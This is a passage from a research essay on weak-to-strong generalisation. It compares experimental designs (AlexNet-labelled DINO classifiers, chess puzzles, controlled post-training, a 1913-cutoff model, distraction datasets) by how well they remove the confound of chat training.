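The students in Burns and colleagues' AlexNet experiment were DINO models, which learn from images without labels. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. The classifier learned from 40,000 images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with AlexNet's guesses as the weak labels. The researchers tested the students on another 10,000 images, of which AlexNet classified 56.6% correctly.

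| Student | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor. The stronger one gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap. The ceilings may be somewhat low because they come from training on only 40,000 correct labels, while AlexNet was trained on ImageNet's much larger training set. Higher ceilings would reduce both PGRs.

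This design involves no chat training. The students had never answered a question or read a category name, so they can't be scored by prompting, and guessing would give 0.1%. Burns and colleagues also argue that the experiment has no pretraining leakage, because the students were never directly trained on any classification task.

Any student still has to learn from the labels which number stands for which animal. There were about 40 training images per category, of which AlexNet would have labelled about 23 correctly. If its mistakes were spread over many other categories, the correct category would usually be the most common label for a group of similar pictures. The student could then beat AlexNet by averaging out the errors, but only because DINO had already learned to represent similar objects in similar ways. A linear classifier on raw pixels would almost certainly do far worse with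 the same labels. Burns and colleagues didn't report that comparison, which would have tested the third condition directly.

In *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision and not the earlier *Position* on train-test overlap, Dong Lao argues that such models still learn under human supervision, because people choose their pictures and training objective even if they never label anything. A photographer centres an object because it matters, and a dataset's creators keep the picture because it fits a category they had in mind. Many training methods also treat altered copies of a picture as showing the same thing. This is reasonable for a mirrored tiger but not for a mirrored road sign, so a person has to decide which alterations are harmless.

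Lao's main evidence is that models in the DINO family did better on ImageNet as they trained on more pictures with one clear object, but their accuracy dropped when the extra pictures were more generic. The quality of a student's representations therefore depends on human choices that happen to suit the test.

This objection weakens the claim about leakage more than the claim about chat training. Human choices helped give DINO its ability to tell objects apart, but nobody trained it to name them when asked. The experiment is still a good test of elicitation, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman abilities, because ImageNet's categories are human ones and the pictures made them easy to discover. Lao recommends testing methods on models with different kinds of pretraining. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a student that had learned from generic scenes and see whether AlexNet's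 labels still helped.

The drawback of the design is its distance from the original problem. A linear classifier for photographs doesn't follow instructions or phrase answers, so it cannot show how an assistant would respond to unreliable human feedback.

### Chess puzzles

Chess is closer to language, because the student reads and writes moves as text. For each puzzle, Burns and colleagues gave the student the list of moves that led to the position, and it had to write the best next move. Their base students had learned the notation in pretraining and didn't need instructions.

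The puzzles also require more than copying moves from the pretraining games, because the people in those games did not always play the best move. But the researchers had included only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player, so the students had practised predicting good moves for a long time before the experiment.

This practice makes the design fail the second condition. With a prompt alone, larger models solved more puzzles than smaller ones, and sometimes more than they did after training on weak labels.

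In a related test, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles. The trained models did better overall than zero-shot prompted models, but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The training seems to have shifted the models towards easy puzzles instead of bringing out further skill on hard ones.

Researchers could lower the prompted score by writing the puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. The weak labels would then have to teach the student the notation, but randomly chosen legal moves could probably teach it too. Without a control trained on such moves, gains from learning the notation would look like hidden chess skill.

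### One base model, two kinds of post-training

Researchers could also add chat training on purpose and measure its effect. They would post-train two copies of a base model on nearly identical data, except that one copy's data would include examples of the test task and the other's would include the same number of unrelated examples. They would then train both copies and the base model on the same weak labels.

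The results might look like these invented ones:

| Student | Accuracy before weak labels | Accuracy after weak labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 75% | 23 points |
| Post-trained without the test task | 66% | 77% | 11 points |
| Post-trained with the test task | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

Here general chat training would reduce the gain by 12 points, and practice at the test task by another 12. Each row would also need a random-label run to show how much of the gain came from the labels' content.

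No weak-to-strong study seems to have done this yet, but much of the material is freely available. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B that share one base model. Some had instruction tuning, some had preference training, and some went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The last group includes one version trained on maths and another trained on code. A maths experiment could use both as students, to compare one trained on the tested subject with one trained on a different subject.

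The comparison would be imperfect because code practice may also improve maths. Olmo 3's ordinary assistant differs from the base model by more than chat training, because the developers started it from a model that had already learned to write out long reasoning. The preference stage of the reasoning version used about 200,000 pairs made with the method of Geng and colleagues, so that version would be a poor choice for testing whether such pairs can improve a student.

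*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) nearly provides the strong ceilings for such an experiment. It trained reward models from a Llama 3.1 8B base model and from several post-trained versions, including different stages of Tülu 3. Starting from Tülu 3 after preference training gave an overall score of 81.6, 11.9% higher than starting from the base model, which implies a base score of about 73. The improvement was over 27% in two categories and about 1% in the other two. In reasoning, instruction tuning added about 8.5%, but later stages reversed most of that. A study with weak labels would therefore need a separate ceiling for each stage and each kind of question.

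Changing the training data is also practical. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) tuned the same Llama base model on three open collections of instructions, then gave each version the same preference training. Average scores across many tests were between 51.9% and 53.1%, so the choice of collection made little difference overall. Removing one task from the data could still affect performance on that task. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a trial closer to the proposed design, in which the OLMo team removed all multilingual examples from the instruction data.

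The runs don't have to be enormous. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used 50,000 examples for general post-training, 49,000 of them from Olmo 3's data and 1,000 about safety. In the same paper, a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, after 4.5 trillion tokens, generalised better after post-training than the final model did. A result from a single base checkpoint could therefore be unusual, which is a reason to repeat the experiment from more than one.

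Even in a perfect version of this experiment, assistant training would still affect the student. FLAN improved on task types that Wei and colleagues had left out of its instruction data, so the copy trained without the test task would still benefit from learning to follow instructions. The base model may have learned from instructions too. Reward modelling is especially hard to exclude, because that would mean leaving out preference training altogether. The design is still attractive because it measures the confound instead of assuming it is absent.

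### New questions and old text

Questions written after a model's training data ended cannot have leaked into that data, so Shao and colleagues' result on the 2025 AIME is more believable than their results on older maths tests. But new questions can still be of a familiar kind. A model trained on thousands of competition problems will have learned how to approach new ones, and chat training may have taught it how to present the answer. New questions therefore rule out memorised answers but leave most of the other effects of chat training in place.

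New problems are also scarce. The AIME has 30 problems a year, while many weak-to-strong experiments use thousands of labelled examples. Researchers could train on old problems and test on new ones, but the student might have seen correct answers to the old problems, and so could recognise wrong weak labels without being any better at maths. New tests also stop being new once developers collect more recent data.

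Another option is to train a model only on text that predates chatbots and modern benchmarks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on text written up to 1913. It comes in base and instruction-tuned versions, and the answers in the tuning data come directly from historical documents. Some other historical models were tuned with help from modern language models, which could bring back the influence that researchers want to exclude.

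The developers tested the model on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and the results suggest that its knowledge reflects the intended cutoff date. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would not achieve this, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does not count such a model among those with a real cutoff.

TypewriterLM would allow an unusually clean comparison between a base student and an instruction-tuned one, but the comparison is useful only if the students can do the task. The supply of old text is small, and much of it comes from scanned pages, so the model may lack abilities that modern models have. Its developers report that the base version is competitive on general benchmarks, but researchers would still need to measure its ceiling on each task in a weak-to-strong experiment.

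The task also has to make sense to a reader from 1913. Sentiment and simple entailment probably would, but modern moral judgements might not. Labels for a dataset such as ETHICS could then teach the student new values instead of eliciting ones it already has. Writing from before 1913 also contains questions with answers, in textbooks for example, so even this student may have learned something about answering questions.

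Comparing models with different training cutoffs could help separate these influences. *Lüshi-1840* mentions families of models with yearly cutoffs, which finance researchers use to keep knowledge of later events out of their tests. If two such models differed only in whether their data included the years after ChatGPT appeared, comparing their starting scores would give a rough estimate of how much chatbot text had helped. It would be rough because the later model's data would also include more text about everything else.

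Researchers could instead suppress a skill that a model is known to have and test whether weak labels bring it back. The model would then start with a low score despite having the skill, but suppression is also a form of training, and it may be easier to reverse than a natural failure to show the skill.

### When truth is not the obvious answer

A different approach is to make the task harder to recognise. Canavan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 models that had no post-training. They used prompts and linear probes to test whether methods that use no labels, or only labels for easy questions, still work when truth is not the most prominent feature of the data.

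In one experiment, the model had to tell a correct solution to a maths problem from an incorrect one, and the researchers added a distraction to one of them at random. When the distraction was a professor agreeing with the solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The maths was the same each time, so the larger drop presumably came from how much the professor's opinion stood out to the model.

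Other datasets already contained a distraction. LIAR contains political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted for political leaning, every method mostly found it. When prompted for accuracy, all but one group of methods still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, in a dataset of comments on news articles, most methods detected toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when prompted for sexual explicitness.

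Weak labels can help more here than on a familiar benchmark. A prompt alone may bring out the wrong concept, and training a student on its own guesses could strengthen it. The student couldn't learn from random labels whether to give the true answer or the professor's.

How much weak labels help would depend on which mistakes the supervisor makes. In the professor experiment, suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time, whether or not the professor is right. A student that always picked the correct solution would match 65% of the labels, and one that always agreed with the professor would match 50%, so training would favour the correct solution. Now suppose the professor sways the supervisor, which is right 90% of the time when the professor is right and 40% when the professor is wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 65%, but a student that always agreed with the professor would now match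 75% of the labels, so training would push the student towards agreeing with the professor.

Canavan and colleagues also changed the balance of the training data. In one task, the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method, a probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, had a ROC AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, what the probe had learned about truth apparently carried over to a different subject. A few correct labels on easy questions may therefore sometimes be more useful than many unlabelled examples of the real task.

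The prompt format may also have affected the scores on this task. The researchers gave the base models a prompt formatted as a conversation with Llama's assistant, with the special markers between turns. A base model is unlikely to have learned that format, whereas a chat-tuned student would be familiar with it, so a base model's poor score need not mean that it couldn't recognise malicious commands.

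In a third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with a ROC AUC above 0.8, but none was much more confident about maths than about politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that one prompting method treated every politically liberal answer as correct. Weak labels would not automatically fix this, because a supervisor that must answer yes or no cannot indicate that a question has no correct answer.

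The researchers did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so we can only infer that weak labels would help on these datasets. Some methods also got a little help from correct labels. For probes trained without labels, the researchers chose whichever end of the direction scored better. In practice, a weak supervisor could make that choice, as in Anthropic's automated study.

These datasets don't remove the chat-training confound by themselves. Chat training teaches a model to pay attention to the question it was asked, so a chat-tuned student might separate accuracy from political leaning with a prompt alone. It might also be more likely to agree with the professor. The datasets are useful because a base student starts with a recognisable mistake, which weak labels can either correct or make worse.

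### Which designs remove the confound?

A design removes the confound if the student cannot have had any chat training, and bounds it if researchers can estimate how much of the result chat training might explain.

| Design | Effect on the chat-training confound | What else could explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and DINO | Removes it | Averaging out errors, with help from well-chosen pictures |
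| Chess with base students | Removes it | Practice from recorded games |
| Hidden preference in poems | Removes any advantage from it | Teaching a new rule |
| Base model trained only on old text | Removes it | Learning the format, or teaching a task the student could not do |
| Post-training with and without the test task | Bounds it | Instruction data in the base model |
| Questions written after the cutoff | Removes memorised answers only | Practice with similar questions |
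| Suppressed skill | Leaves it, and adds another kind of training | Undoing the suppression |
| Datasets where truth is less prominent | Removes it only with a base student | Learning to ignore the distraction |

Most designs that remove chat training do so by moving away from the work people would want to supervise. Image classifiers and chess models don't need to be helpful, and a model whose training data ends in 1913 may not be capable enough. Controlled post-training stays closer to the original problem. The most informative test would probably combine it with datasets like those of Canavan and colleagues, so that the student has the relevant knowledge but often answers a plain prompt with something else.
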